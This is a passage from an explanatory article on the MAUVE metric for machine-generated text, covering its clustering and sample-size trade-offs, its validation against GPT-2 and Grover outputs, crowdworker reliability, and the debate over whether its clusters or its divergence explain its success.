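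The mid-point summary uses only λ = 1/2. With KL divergence, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.078 in the example. On GPT-2 text, the area, the frontier integral and the mid-point summary gave almost identical rankings of the settings.

### How many clusters and how many texts

Clustering can hide differences between distributions. If k-means had merged the first and third clusters in the example, both histograms would be (0.7, 0.3) and the model would get a perfect score of 1. Djolonga and colleagues proved that grouping texts can never make two distributions look further apart than they are, so too few clusters make a model look better than it is. They also found that, for fixed clusters, small samples tend to have the opposite effect, because random gaps in the histograms look like real differences.

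Pillutla and colleagues put limits on both errors. For n texts a side and k suitably chosen clusters, the expected error of the frontier integral is at most

C · [(√(k/n) + k/n) · log n + 1/k]

where C is a fixed constant. The terms with n in them come from sampling and grow with the number of clusters. The term 1/k comes from clustering and shrinks with it. Leaving out C and log n, the terms for 5,000 texts a side are:

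| Clusters | Sampling: √(k/n) + k/n | Clustering: 1/k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.121 |
| 100 | 0.161 | 0.010 | 0.171 |
| 500 | 0.416 | 0.002 | 0.418 |

These sums show how the limit changes with k, but they do not estimate the actual error because C is unknown. The sampling and clustering terms balance when k is roughly the cube root of n. For 5,000 texts, that is about 17, far below the 500 that Pillutla and colleagues used. Their formula also implies that doubling k requires about twice as many texts to keep the sampling error the same, and that halving the sampling error for a given k requires about four times as many.

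Using 500 clusters may still be sensible. The term 1/k applies to the best possible clusters, which group texts by the ratio P(x)/Q(x). Nobody knows this ratio, and k-means instead groups texts by their embeddings, so may need many more clusters to separate regions where the model writes too much from regions where it writes too little.

The sampling term also assumes the worst case, in which texts are spread evenly over the clusters. More exactly, its main part is the sum of √(p/n) over all clusters, where p is a cluster's share of the texts. With 500 clusters whose shares fall off in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, this sum is only about a quarter of what it is for an even spread. Pillutla and colleagues cite such cases to justify a large k.

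They also compared the limit with the actual sampling error by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from their GPT-2 Large texts. With 64 clusters, the error fell faster than the limit as the samples grew. An error that shifts every model's score by a similar amount also has little effect on their ranking.

Such an error affects the scores themselves. With 5,000 texts a side and 500 clusters, the average cluster contains about ten texts from each collection, and a count of ten typically varies by about three from sample to sample. A rough calculation with raw counts and c = 5 suggests that two random samples from the same distribution would score about 0.97 instead of 1. A perfect model would score no higher, so a score of 0.95 is only about 0.02 below the practical maximum.

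### Estimating the frontier without clusters

Pillutla and colleagues tried other methods of computing the frontier from the same embeddings. These methods all estimate the ratio P(x)/Q(x) near each text, because the divergences depend only on this ratio.

The nearest-neighbour estimator pools both collections and finds the texts closest to a given text. If seven of its ten nearest neighbours are human and three are generated, the estimated ratio is 7/3. This works poorly in many dimensions, so the embeddings were first reduced to a few principal components. Five or ten were enough to reproduce the main trends. With more than 100, the estimates could become inconsistent. The estimated KL(P‖R_λ) sometimes rose as λ increased, although adding more of P to the mixture can't move it further from P.

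The classifier estimator trains a classifier on part of the texts and applies it to the rest. If there are equal numbers of human and machine texts and the classifier gives a text an 80 percent probability of being human, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Pillutla and colleagues deliberately used a simple classifier, logistic regression on the embeddings. A classifier that separates the two collections perfectly would give a probability near 0 or 1 to every text, and the ratios would give little information about how the distributions differ.

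They also tried fitting a Gaussian to each collection, as Fréchet distance does, and computing the frontier between the two Gaussians. This method was sensitive to the number of principal components and performed much worse with 100 components.

With well-chosen parameters, the rankings from all these methods had Spearman correlations of 0.95 to 1 with the k-means ranking. The nearest-neighbour and classifier methods could not separate nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 from p = 0.95, whereas k-means ranked 0.95 higher. The classifier method also ranked GPT-2 Medium above GPT-2 Small for ancestral sampling, although people preferred the smaller model's text. Pillutla and colleagues recommend k-means because it takes little compute and depends less on careful tuning.

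### Practical recommendations

Pillutla and colleagues recommend MAUVE only when a model should match both the quality and the variety of human text. In machine translation, for example, a correct translation matters more than a varied vocabulary, so a model may deserve a good score even if the distribution of its text differs from that of human text.

MAUVE's developers recommend at least 1,000 texts in each collection, and a few thousand in their software documentation. They report that smaller samples usually give scores that are too high, making the collections look too similar, whereas Djolonga and colleagues found that small samples make distributions look too different. Both can be right if researchers use fewer clusters for smaller samples, because fewer clusters hide differences. Smoothing can also raise the score. With 500 clusters, it adds the equivalent of 250 texts to each collection,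 spread evenly across the clusters. This has little effect on a collection of 5,000 texts but outweighs the data in a collection of 100.

The texts should have at least 256 tokens and preferably 512, because scores for shorter texts often don't distinguish between generation settings. Researchers should also repeat the evaluation with new samples and new random starts for k-means, and report how much the scores vary. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, GPT-2 Large scored 0.952 and GPT-2 XL scored 0.955, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.004 over five runs. A difference this small may be due to chance, so Pillutla and colleagues advise using more texts or more runs for such comparisons.

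Scores are comparable only if everything except the model and its decoding method stays the same. For GPT-2 Medium with ancestral sampling, smoothing alone raised the score from 0.373 to 0.446. The value of c has an even larger effect in the three-cluster example. Pillutla and colleagues used a different value for each estimator: 5 for k-means, 10 for nearest neighbours, 2.5 for the classifier and 1 for the Gaussian method. The encoder, the number of clusters, the length of the texts and the choice of human texts also affect the score. To compare a new model with a published one, researchers therefore have to score texts from both models in the same way, against the same human collection.

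## The 2021 test of MAUVE on GPT-2 and Grover

When Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE in 2021, they compared its rankings with patterns known from earlier research, with the preferences of crowdworkers and with the accuracy of trained discriminators. Four sizes of GPT-2 (Small, Medium, Large and XL) produced most of the texts by continuing web pages. A version of GPT-2 Medium with extra training on stories continued stories from a Reddit writing forum. Grover (Base, Large and Mega), a 2019 model, wrote news articles from their headline, date, author and publication.

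### Known differences between decoding methods

Earlier research had found that greedy decoding produces repetitive text and that nucleus sampling usually produces better text than ancestral sampling. A good metric should therefore rank greedy decoding last and nucleus sampling first. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on web text:

| Metric | Better if | Greedy | Ancestral | Nucleus, p = 0.95 | Adversarial |
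|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | higher | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Generation perplexity (gap) | lower | 11.3 | 19.3 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Zipf coefficient (gap) | lower | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Self-BLEU (gap) | lower | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| ε-perplexity | lower | 498 | 11.4 | 13.7 | – |
| Sparsemax score | higher | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | – |

A gap is the difference between the metric's value for generated text and its value for human text. ε-perplexity is test-set perplexity with a small probability added to every token, so that truncation doesn't make it infinite. The sparsemax score also measures how well a truncated model predicts human text.

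As expected, MAUVE ranks nucleus sampling first, ancestral sampling second and greedy decoding last, with greedy decoding far below the other two. Generation perplexity ranks greedy decoding above ancestral sampling, ε-perplexity ranks ancestral above nucleus sampling, and the sparsemax score doesn't separate those two. The Zipf coefficient also gives the expected order, but its gaps from human text for greedy decoding and ancestral sampling differ by only 0.001 before rounding. The adversarial decoder's gibberish has the smallest perplexity gap in the table but a MAUVE score of only 0.06.

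MAUVE also gives lower scores to more repetitive text. With GPT-2 Small, greedy decoding scored 0.008 and ordinary beam search scored between 0.02 and 0.03. Preventing beam search from repeating any four-token sequence raised its score to about 0.35, still well below the 0.589 for ancestral sampling.

The evidence that nucleus sampling beats ancestral sampling is weaker. Pillutla and colleagues tried four values of p for each GPT-2 model and reported the one with the highest MAUVE score, so they compared the best of four nucleus scores with a single ancestral score. On stories, ancestral sampling scored 0.905. Nucleus sampling scored lower at p = 0.9 and p = 0.92, and higher only at p = 0.95. With Grover Large, ancestral sampling scored 0.794 and the best of five nucleus settings scored 0.750. Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that which method should score higher depends on p and on the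 task.

### Model size and text length

Larger models generally write better text, and under nucleus sampling MAUVE rose with the size of GPT-2, from 0.878 for Small to 0.915 for Medium, 0.936 for Large and 0.940 for XL. The increase from Large to XL is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The perplexity gaps, in the same order, were 11.2, 8.5, 0.9 and 1.5, which wrongly puts Large ahead of XL. ε-perplexity and the sparsemax score ranked all four sizes correctly.

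Under ancestral sampling, GPT-2 Medium had a MAUVE score of 0.373, below GPT-2 Small's 0.589. The crowdworkers also rated Medium's text as slightly less human-like. Pillutla and colleagues wrote in 2021 that MAUVE was the only automatic metric to show this reversal, but their own figures also show it for generation perplexity, the Zipf coefficient and Self-BLEU. In their 2023 follow-up, they credit generation perplexity too. The reversal in the human scores is small enough to be due to chance, and Medium scored higher than Small on which text made more sense.

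To test the effect of length, Pillutla and colleagues cut the human and generated texts at various points. Their conference poster shows MAUVE falling at each step from 128 to 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens for every size of GPT-2. They expected this because long generated texts tend to wander off the subject. Generation perplexity rose and fell irregularly for two of the models. Under nucleus sampling, Fréchet distance wrongly showed longer texts as closer to human text for all four sizes. The sparsemax score stayed constant because it is calculated without generated text.

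A true divergence between two distributions of texts can't shrink as the texts get longer, because anyone who can tell the two apart from the first 128 tokens can still do so with 1,024 by ignoring the rest. This is a better reason to expect MAUVE's score to fall with length than the quality of the writing. Fréchet distance, which compares only the means and covariances of embeddings, isn't guaranteed to behave this way. Neither is MAUVE after the encoder and the clustering, so the result had to be checked by experiment. The fall doesn't prove that GPT-2's writing deteriorates. The texts include the human-written opening of 35 tokens, which makes up 27 percent of a 128-token text but only 3 percent of a 1,024-token text, so the score would probably drop even if the model wrote equally well throughout.

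### The human study

Pillutla and colleagues then asked 214 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare text from nine sources. Eight were GPT-2 settings, which combined each model size with either ancestral or nucleus sampling, and the ninth was human-written continuations. The workers gave 90 ratings for each of the 36 possible pairs, 3,240 in all.

For each rating, a worker read the opening of a web page and two continuations of at most 256 tokens, then chose which continuation was more interesting or creative, which made more sense, and which was more likely to have been written by a person. Workers could choose either text "definitely" or "slightly", or call a tie. Pillutla and colleagues ignored the difference between "definitely" and "slightly" and assigned ties to one side at random. They hand-picked 1,831 of 5,000 openings for the ratings because many web pages begin with menus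 or error messages. The MAUVE scores were computed from all 5,000 openings and from texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so the scores and the ratings were based on somewhat different material.

A Bradley–Terry model turned the answers to each question into strengths, which Pillutla and colleagues multiplied by 100. On this scale, a difference of 10 points means that people choose the stronger setting 52.5 percent of the time. The table shows the strengths for the question about human authorship beside three metrics, with each metric's rank in brackets:

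| Source | Strength | MAUVE | Perplexity gap | Zipf gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 47.3 | | | |
| XL, nucleus | 15.7 | 0.940 (1) | 1.5 (2) | 0.014 (2) |
| Large, nucleus | 12.6 | 0.936 (2) | 0.9 (1) | 0.015 (3) |
| XL, ancestral | 9.0 | 0.882 (4) | 19.3 (6) | 0.022 (4) |
| Medium, nucleus | −3.4 | 0.915 (3) | 8.5 (3) | 0.005 (1) |
| Large, ancestral | −6.9 | 0.845 (6) | 17.5 (5) | 0.022 (5) |
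| Small, nucleus | −15.8 | 0.878 (5) | 11.2 (4) | 0.060 (7) |
| Small, ancestral | −27.5 | 0.589 (7) | 89.3 (7) | 0.026 (6) |
| Medium, ancestral | −30.8 | 0.373 (8) | 116.7 (8) | 0.080 (8) |

Human text would beat the best setting about 58 percent of the time. Across the eight settings, the Spearman correlations with the three human rankings were:

| Metric | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
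|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| Zipf coefficient | 0.833 | 0.524 | 0.690 |
| Generation perplexity | 0.810 | 0.643 | 0.738 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.738 | 0.524 | 0.595 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.524 |
| Repetition | −0.167 | −0.143 | −0.071 |

Distinct-4 is the number of different four-token sequences in a collection divided by the total number of four-token sequences, and repetition is the share of texts that end in a repeated phrase. For every metric except MAUVE, the test uses the difference between the metric's value for machine text and its value for human text.

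MAUVE has the highest correlation in all three columns, but the columns are not independent tests, because the workers answered the three questions so similarly. Across the eight settings, the human-like ranking correlates at 0.952 with the sensible ranking and at 0.881 with the interesting ranking.

### How much eight settings can show

With eight settings, MAUVE's correlation of 0.952 means that the squared differences in rank add up to 4. Its order differs from the workers' order by two swaps of neighbours: XL ancestral with Medium nucleus, and Large ancestral with Small nucleus. For the Zipf coefficient, the squared differences add up to 14, mostly because it ranks Medium nucleus first and the workers ranked it fourth. It also reverses the two settings of GPT-2 Small. The metrics are closer when compared by pairs of settings. Of the 28 possible pairs, MAUVE orders 26 as the workers did,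 the Zipf coefficient 24 and generation perplexity 23.

A standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.99 for MAUVE's correlation and 0.29 to 0.97 for the Zipf coefficient's. The approximation is crude for so few settings, and it assumes they were drawn at random from all possible settings, which they were not. Still, these figures alone are not enough to conclude that MAUVE would beat the Zipf coefficient, which is based on simple word counts, on eight other settings.

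The human ranking is uncertain too. If all 3,240 ratings were independent, the difference between two strengths would have a standard error of about 10 points. Five of the seven gaps between neighbours in the table are smaller than that, and none reaches 20. Medium nucleus and Large ancestral, for example, are 3.5 points apart, a preference of 51 to 49. If that preference had gone the other way, MAUVE's correlation would have been 0.881. By a rough calculation, even a metric that matched people's true preferences perfectly would have an average correlation of about 0.92 with strengths measured this imprecisely. MAUVE's 0.952 is above that, so this study could not have identified a better metric.

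The same uncertainty excuses MAUVE's two mistakes. The workers' preferences in those pairs were only about 53 to 47 and 52 to 48.

MAUVE's lead does not depend on a few very poor settings, which can inflate a correlation. The human study left out greedy decoding, and MAUVE's lead grows when the two weakest settings are removed. These are GPT-2 Small and Medium with ancestral sampling, which come last or nearly last on most of the metrics. Without them, MAUVE's correlation falls to 0.886, the Zipf coefficient's to 0.657 and generation perplexity's to 0.543.

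In their 2023 follow-up, Pillutla and colleagues reported a stricter correlation that allows for variation in the metric between runs. They moved each setting's score up or down by one standard deviation, in whichever combination gave the lowest correlation with the human ranking. This gives 0.857, 0.714 and 0.762 on the three questions for the smoothed version of MAUVE, compared with 0.810, 0.643 and 0.738 for generation perplexity. They still describe MAUVE's correlations as substantially higher, but on the first question the squared rank differences now sum to 12 for MAUVE and 16 for perplexity. The calculation also omits the uncertainty in the human strengths, which is the larger problem.

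Fréchet distance had the same three worst-case correlations as MAUVE, so on this evidence the human study gives no reason to prefer MAUVE. The main evidence for preferring it is the length test.

### Are the expected orderings independent evidence?

The tests on decoding and size partly repeat the human study. The study's eight settings each combine a model size with a decoding method, and the workers mostly preferred larger models and nucleus sampling. Someone who knew only the size and decoding method of each setting could have predicted most of the ranking without reading any of the texts.

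Ranking the settings by model size, with nucleus above ancestral sampling within each size, gives an order that correlates with the three human rankings at 0.881, 0.810 and 0.952. MAUVE's correlations are 0.952, 0.810 and 0.857, which are no better on average. A good rule is easy to find after seeing the results, but a rule with the opposite priority, which puts all nucleus settings above all ancestral ones and then sorts by size, also reaches 0.857 on the first question. Both rules score higher on that question than every metric tested except MAUVE.

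The test shows what a metric adds to such rules only in the six pairs where the two expectations conflict, because a larger model with ancestral sampling is compared with a smaller one with nucleus sampling. MAUVE orders four of these pairs as the workers did, generation perplexity three, and the Zipf coefficient five. A rule that always picks nucleus sampling agrees with the workers on three.

The first set of tests still has some value, because MAUVE has no information about which model produced a text, and generation perplexity put the two largest models in the wrong order on the same texts under both decoding methods. The tests show that MAUVE can detect large, familiar differences, but they provide very little evidence that it can settle a comparison when researchers don't already know the answer, which is the usual reason for running a metric.

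The result also depends on how one computes the score. MAUVE's correlation with the same human judgements was far lower when Liu and colleagues, who developed CHORD, redid the scoring in 2026.

### Can crowdworkers judge generated text?

Two studies published in the same year as MAUVE raised doubts about the kind of judges used to test it. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to decide whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a model. Each worker read five passages. Workers were right 57.9 percent of the time when the model was GPT-2 XL and 49.9 percent of the time, about chance, when it was GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model from 2020. Agreement between workers was close to zero.

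Clark and colleagues also analysed 150 of the explanations that workers gave in the GPT-3 experiments. Of the reasons given, 47 percent concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only 25 percent concerned content. Workers disagreed about whether the same features, including spelling mistakes, pointed to a human author or a machine. Showing workers three practice examples with the answers doubled the share of reasons that concerned content, but raised accuracy only to 55 percent.

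In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers rate stories of up to 150 words, some written by people and some by GPT-2 Medium. Workers who saw only one kind of story gave both kinds similar average scores, whereas English teachers rated the human stories higher. Results also changed when new workers did an identical task on another day. The average coherence rating of the same human stories was 4.11 on one day and 3.92 on another, and agreement between workers fell from low to nonexistent. On average, 42 percent of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, although the researchers had screened out workers with poor records.

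In the MAUVE study, Pillutla and colleagues discarded answers that workers gave in under 25 seconds, and the average response took 47 seconds. In that time, a worker had to read two continuations, together about 300 to 370 words, and answer three questions. Even if workers spent all of that time reading, they would have had to read roughly 370 to 480 words a minute, so many must have skimmed.

There are some reasons to trust the study's ratings. Karpinska and colleagues found that workers could distinguish human from generated stories when they saw them side by side, and the MAUVE study used side-by-side comparisons throughout. However, only eight of its 36 pairs included a human text, while the other 28 compared two machine texts. The workers in Clark and colleagues' study also did better than chance at telling human text from text by GPT-2, the model family that Pillutla and colleagues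 tested. With hundreds of ratings per setting, random errors from careless workers largely average out.

If most workers judge by grammar and style, a high correlation with their ratings means that a metric tracks grammar and style, and collecting more ratings would not remove this shared bias. The bias may also explain why the workers gave such similar answers to three different questions.

Pillutla and colleagues mention both studies in a footnote. They accept that human evaluation may not always be consistent, but call human judgement the gold standard for open-ended generation, a position they repeated in 2023. It is reasonable to give human judgement the most weight, since text is written for people to read, but this applies more to careful readers than to hurried ones. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports that as generated text improved,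 researchers had already begun to use English teachers or judges trained in person. Repeating the 2021 study on later models with the same kind of workers would probably have produced mostly noise.

### Agreement with discriminators

Discriminators provide a check that doesn't depend on crowdworkers. Pillutla and colleagues report these correlations between each metric's ranking of the settings and the ranking by discriminator accuracy:

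| Metric | News (Grover) | Stories (GPT-2 Medium) |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.956 | 0.893 |
| Repetition | 0.792 | 0.250 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.653 | 0.750 |
| Zipf coefficient | 0.595 | 0.643 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.516 | 0.857 |
| Generation perplexity | 0.468 | 0.643 |

For news, the 2021 paper attributes the 0.956 correlation to the Grover Mega discriminator, but its appendix lists 0.956 for Grover Large and 0.925 for Grover Mega. The 2023 follow-up also names Grover Large. With discriminators based on BERT or GPT-2, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.83. MAUVE's agreement with a discriminator therefore depends a good deal on which discriminator researchers train.

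Many of the news discriminators were also nearly perfect. Grover Mega identified Grover Base text with an accuracy of 99.93 percent under ancestral sampling and 99.95 percent under nucleus sampling, so the order of those two settings depends on a difference of 0.02 percentage points. The difference was much larger for text by Grover Mega, where accuracy fell from 97.3 percent with ancestral sampling to 88.7 percent with nucleus sampling, but MAUVE rose only from 0.808 to 0.813.

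Unlike the human study, the discriminator tests included greedy decoding, which ranked last by both MAUVE and discriminator accuracy. The margin was wide for MAUVE and the story discriminators, but the news discriminators were only a few hundredths of a point more accurate on greedy text than on Grover Base's other text. Without greedy decoding, the correlation for stories falls from 0.893 across seven settings to 0.829 across six. For news, it is 0.886 across the six non-greedy settings for which the paper prints scores.

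The result for stories has two further weaknesses. First, Self-BLEU does nearly as well as MAUVE, with squared rank differences of 8 for Self-BLEU and 6 for MAUVE, and the two metrics tie at 0.905 in the 2023 follow-up. Second, the discriminator was a simple classifier on top of an unmodified GPT-2 Large, the same model that supplies MAUVE's embeddings. The discriminator and MAUVE would both miss any difference between human and generated stories that GPT-2 Large doesn't represent, and they would still agree.

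## Why MAUVE worked: the clusters or the divergence

MAUVE has three parts: an encoder, a clustering of the embeddings, and a divergence that compares the cluster histograms of human and machine text. The 2021 comparison with human judges tested all three together. MAUVE's developers credited its success to the third part, the area under the divergence frontier. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, argue that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons". They attribute its success to the clusters and argue that older divergences would work just as well.

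### What the histograms leave out

MAUVE's definition concerns distributions over texts, but the software compares distributions over clusters. Pimentel and colleagues worked out how the two are related. Every text x belongs to exactly one cluster c, so its probability is that of the cluster times that of the text within the cluster. This holds for both P and Q, and the logarithm of their ratio therefore splits in two:

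log [P(x) / Q(x)] = log [P(c) / Q(c)] + log [P(x | c) / Q(x | c)]

Averaging over human texts gives

KL over texts = KL over clusters + average KL within clusters

where the last term weights each cluster by its share of human text. A KL divergence is never negative, so the KL divergence over clusters is only a lower bound on the one over texts. MAUVE ignores the last term.

Suppose people and a model write only four sentences, with these probabilities in percent:

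| Sentence | Cluster | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rained all day. | Weather | 40 | 10 |
| Rain fell from dawn to dusk. | Weather | 10 | 40 |
| United won again. | Football | 25 | 25 |
| United lost again. | Football | 25 | 25 |

Both histograms are (50, 50), so the KL divergence over clusters is 0 and the MAUVE score is 1, the maximum. The divergence over texts is 0.4 · log₂ 4 + 0.1 · log₂ ¼ = 0.6 bits, all of it from within the weather cluster. If the model never wrote the first sentence, the divergence over texts would be infinite, but the histograms could still be identical.

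Clustering does not reduce the divergence if all texts in a cluster have the same ratio P(x)/Q(x). Here the ratios are 4, ¼, 1 and 1, so giving each weather sentence its own cluster would recover the full 0.6 bits. In practice, k-means groups texts by their embeddings, not by this ratio.

A rough comparison suggests that k-means loses much of the difference between human and machine text. For GPT-2 Large with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, Pillutla and colleagues report a total variation distance of 0.19 between the histograms. Most of this could be sampling noise, since two samples of 5,000 human texts spread evenly over 500 clusters would differ by about 0.17. Ippolito and colleagues, however, used a BERT discriminator to show that the distance for nearly the same setting is at least 0.62. Their excerpts were shorter and had less human-written context, so the figures aren't strictly comparable,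 but the gap is large.

### Five divergences, on texts and on clusters

Pimentel and colleagues tested the approximation on the same eight kinds of GPT-2 setting as the 2021 study and reused its human judgements. Each model continued the first ten words of 5,000 web texts. They formed 500 clusters by running k-means on GPT-2 XL embeddings. For a comparison without clusters, they fitted a 5-gram model, which uses counts to predict each word from the four before it, to each collection of texts. They chose this crude model because its errors should differ from GPT-2's. Using the evaluated model itself to estimate human text would make the distance zero by definition.

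Pimentel and colleagues first checked both estimates against the probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to its own texts. The 5-gram estimates correlated strongly with those probabilities for all four model sizes. The cluster shares correlated negatively, so texts in larger clusters tended to be less probable. They conclude that a divergence between cluster histograms is probably a poor estimate of the divergence between texts.

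The negative correlation doesn't prove this by itself. A divergence depends on the ratio P(x)/Q(x), and clusters that grouped texts by this ratio would give the correct divergence even if their sizes were unrelated to how probable each text is. The discriminator result is better evidence.

They then computed KL(P‖Q), its exponential (the counterpart of perplexity), KL(Q‖P), Jensen–Shannon divergence and MAUVE's area in both ways, and correlated each with the human judgements. All five correlated more strongly when computed on clusters, and the cluster versions varied less between repeated runs. KL(Q‖P) and Jensen–Shannon divergence correlated slightly better with the judgements than the area did.

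With eight settings and such uncertain human rankings, that slight lead means little. The more important results are that every divergence improved on clusters and that none needed the area to do well. But replacing 5-gram models with clusters adds two steps, an encoder that embeds the texts and k-means, which groups the embeddings. The experiment doesn't show which of these steps helped.

### Which differences the clusters detect

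To find out what the clusters represent, Pimentel and colleagues labelled each cluster with the most common category among its training texts and used the labels to classify new texts. With many clusters, the labels predicted whether a Yelp review was positive or negative, even when the clusters came from ordinary web text. They predicted the author of a news article or the topic of a forum post reasonably well only when the clusters came from the news or forum texts themselves. The embeddings therefore contain information about style and subject, but clusters formed on web text probably don't separate texts by style or subject. Clusters also explained only about 20 percent of the variation in how much punctuation or how many function words a text contains, even with larger encoders.

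A second test used altered human text. Pimentel and colleagues took 2,500 web texts as the reference and compared them with another 2,500, which they changed in several ways. The example sentence here is invented:

| Alteration | "The ship sailed into the harbour before the storm" becomes | Effect on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Remove articles | ship sailed into harbour before storm | almost none |
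| Cut to a third of the length | The ship sailed | larger than for removing articles |
| Swap first halves between texts | (the beginning of one text, then the end of another) | noticeable increase |
| Shuffle all words | harbour the before ship storm into the sailed the | very large |
| Remove stopwords | ship sailed harbour storm | very large |

Stopwords are common words with a mainly grammatical role, such as "into", "that" and the articles. All the divergences rank the altered collections in the same order when computed on clusters, which is further evidence that the choice of divergence matters little.

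On every cluster-based divergence, human text with every "a", "an" and "the" removed was closer to the reference than GPT-2 XL's text was. Almost every long English text contains an article, so the distributions of altered and reference text hardly overlap, and their true total variation distance is close to 1. A discriminator could identify the altered texts by checking for the word "the". Nearly all of this difference lies within the clusters, in the term that MAUVE leaves out.

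Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity may be an advantage. The best language models already write grammatical sentences, so they are more likely to differ in coherence over a whole passage. Swapping the first halves shows that the clusters capture coherence to some extent. A metric that also reacted to every small difference in word counts might obscure differences in coherence.

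The same insensitivity makes the metric easier to game. A developer who tuned a model for a high MAUVE score would have little reason to fix a defect such as missing articles and could gain more by matching the length of human texts. Pimentel and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt how robust such metrics are. They tested only English.

### The 2023 reply

Pillutla and colleagues answered in their 2023 paper that clustering is not the key ingredient. With well-chosen parameters, their estimates from nearest neighbours, classifiers and Gaussians, which use no clusters, matched the k-means ranking closely and had correlations of at least 0.857 with the human-like ranking. (This and the following correlations with human rankings are the stricter, worst-case kind.)

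They then kept the clusters and changed the divergence. KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation are all f-divergences, which average some function of the ratio P(x)/Q(x). They tried seven f-divergences and frontier summaries, which ranked the settings almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 or more with the default MAUVE score. Six of them had a correlation of 0.857 with the human-like ranking, while the frontier integral reached 0.929. The difference comes from one pair of settings, GPT-2 XL with ancestral sampling and GPT-2 Small with nucleus sampling, which the frontier integral separates slightly better. Their area scores are 0.908 and 0.906, a gap well within the variation between runs, so the frontier integral's higher correlation is no reason to prefer it.

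Optimal transport gave less consistent results. It pairs human points with generated points so that the average squared distance between them is as small as possible. In the earlier example on a line, with human texts at −7, −6, 6 and 7 and generated texts at −9, −2, 2 and 9, the squared distances are 4, 16, 16 and 4. Their average is 10, whereas the Fréchet distance is 0.

On real embeddings, optimal transport ranked GPT-2 Medium below GPT-2 Small under nucleus sampling and rated longer generated texts as closer to human text, as Fréchet distance also does. Both errors disappeared when Pillutla and colleagues moved probability between cluster centres instead of individual texts. They suggest that clustering may stabilise the estimate, but it did not improve agreement with people, which stayed at 0.810 on the human-like question.

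Changing how they represented the texts had a much larger effect:

| Representation | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 embeddings | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.762 |
| GloVe word vectors | 0.928 | 0.738 | 0.833 |
| Shared three-token sequences | 0.500 | 0.262 | 0.429 |
| Shared subsequences with gaps | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

GloVe, a method from 2014, gives each word the same vector in every context, and Pillutla and colleagues averaged these vectors over each text. The last two rows use string kernels, which measure similarity by counting the token sequences that two texts share. The kernels were slow to compute, so the tests used only 800 and 200 texts a side instead of 5,000, which probably explains some of the kernels' poor performance. But they did poorly even though Pillutla and colleagues chose their parameters to agree with the human rankings as well as possible.

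They also tried computing the frontier directly from the models' probabilities, without embeddings. This gave a correlation of 0.371 with the human-like ranking and wrongly favoured ancestral over nucleus sampling. But the test was unfair to the direct method, because the probabilities of human text are unknown and they used GPT-2 XL's instead. GPT-2 XL with ancestral sampling then automatically gets a perfect score, a circularity that Pimentel and colleagues had avoided by using 5-gram models.

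The choice among neural encoders mattered less. Rankings from GPT-2 embeddings correlated at 0.962 with rankings from RoBERTa embeddings on web text, and at 0.971 with rankings from Grover embeddings on news. The GPT-2 and Grover encoders both placed Grover's articles closer to real news than GPT-2's articles, so GPT-2's embeddings did not favour GPT-2's own text.

### Where the two groups still differ

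Both groups found that MAUVE's area has no special advantage over other divergences, and that comparing embeddings works much better than comparing raw strings. They disagree about whether the clusters themselves matter. The 2023 results show that the clusters aren't necessary, but every successful method still pools information from texts with similar embeddings, because five thousand texts are far too few to estimate the probability of each text separately. K-means pools within fixed groups, while the nearest-neighbour method pools within a separate neighbourhood for each text. In both cases, the encoder determines which texts count as similar.

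In the 2023 paper, several estimates rank the settings similarly. They could also do so if they all missed the same differences, so the paper leaves open whether the score approximates the true divergence between texts.

The GloVe result counts against Pimentel and colleagues' explanation that clusters work because they capture syntax and coherence. Averaged word vectors stay the same when the words are shuffled, yet they matched the human rankings at least as well as GPT-2 embeddings did. Differences in vocabulary were apparently enough to rank these eight settings. Pillutla and colleagues still prefer GPT-2 embeddings because they can detect shuffled words, which the human study did not test.

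Even if clustering has little effect on rankings, it affects the scores that papers report. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a metric based on optimal transport, found that the MAUVE score of one diffusion language model was still changing at 5,000 texts when the number of clusters was a tenth of the number of texts. Franca and Tong found that all their trained models scored higher with 128 texts a side than with 1,024. On OpenWebText, the gap between the best and worst model also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.36.

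Later work, including Liu and colleagues' comparison of encoders and distances for CHORD, also supports the emphasis on the encoder. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a paper on generating synthetic text that protects privacy, found that weaker encoders can give the same dataset a higher MAUVE score. It also notes that several common encoders read only the first 75 to 256 tokens by default, so the rest of a longer text doesn't affect the score. MAUVE normally takes GPT-2 embeddings from the last token, which can make the score insensitive to the start of a text. *SOL* reports that MAUVE failed to detect random tokens there. Averaging the embeddings of all tokens fixed this, but the score then reached its limit at low levels of corruption.

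## Contrastive search: a decoding method that people preferred and MAUVE ranked low

The 2021 human study compared only two decoding methods, ancestral and nucleus sampling. Two methods introduced in 2022, contrastive search and contrastive decoding, were a harder test for MAUVE. People preferred text from contrastive search by about two to one, but MAUVE ranked contrastive decoding higher.

### How the two methods choose a token

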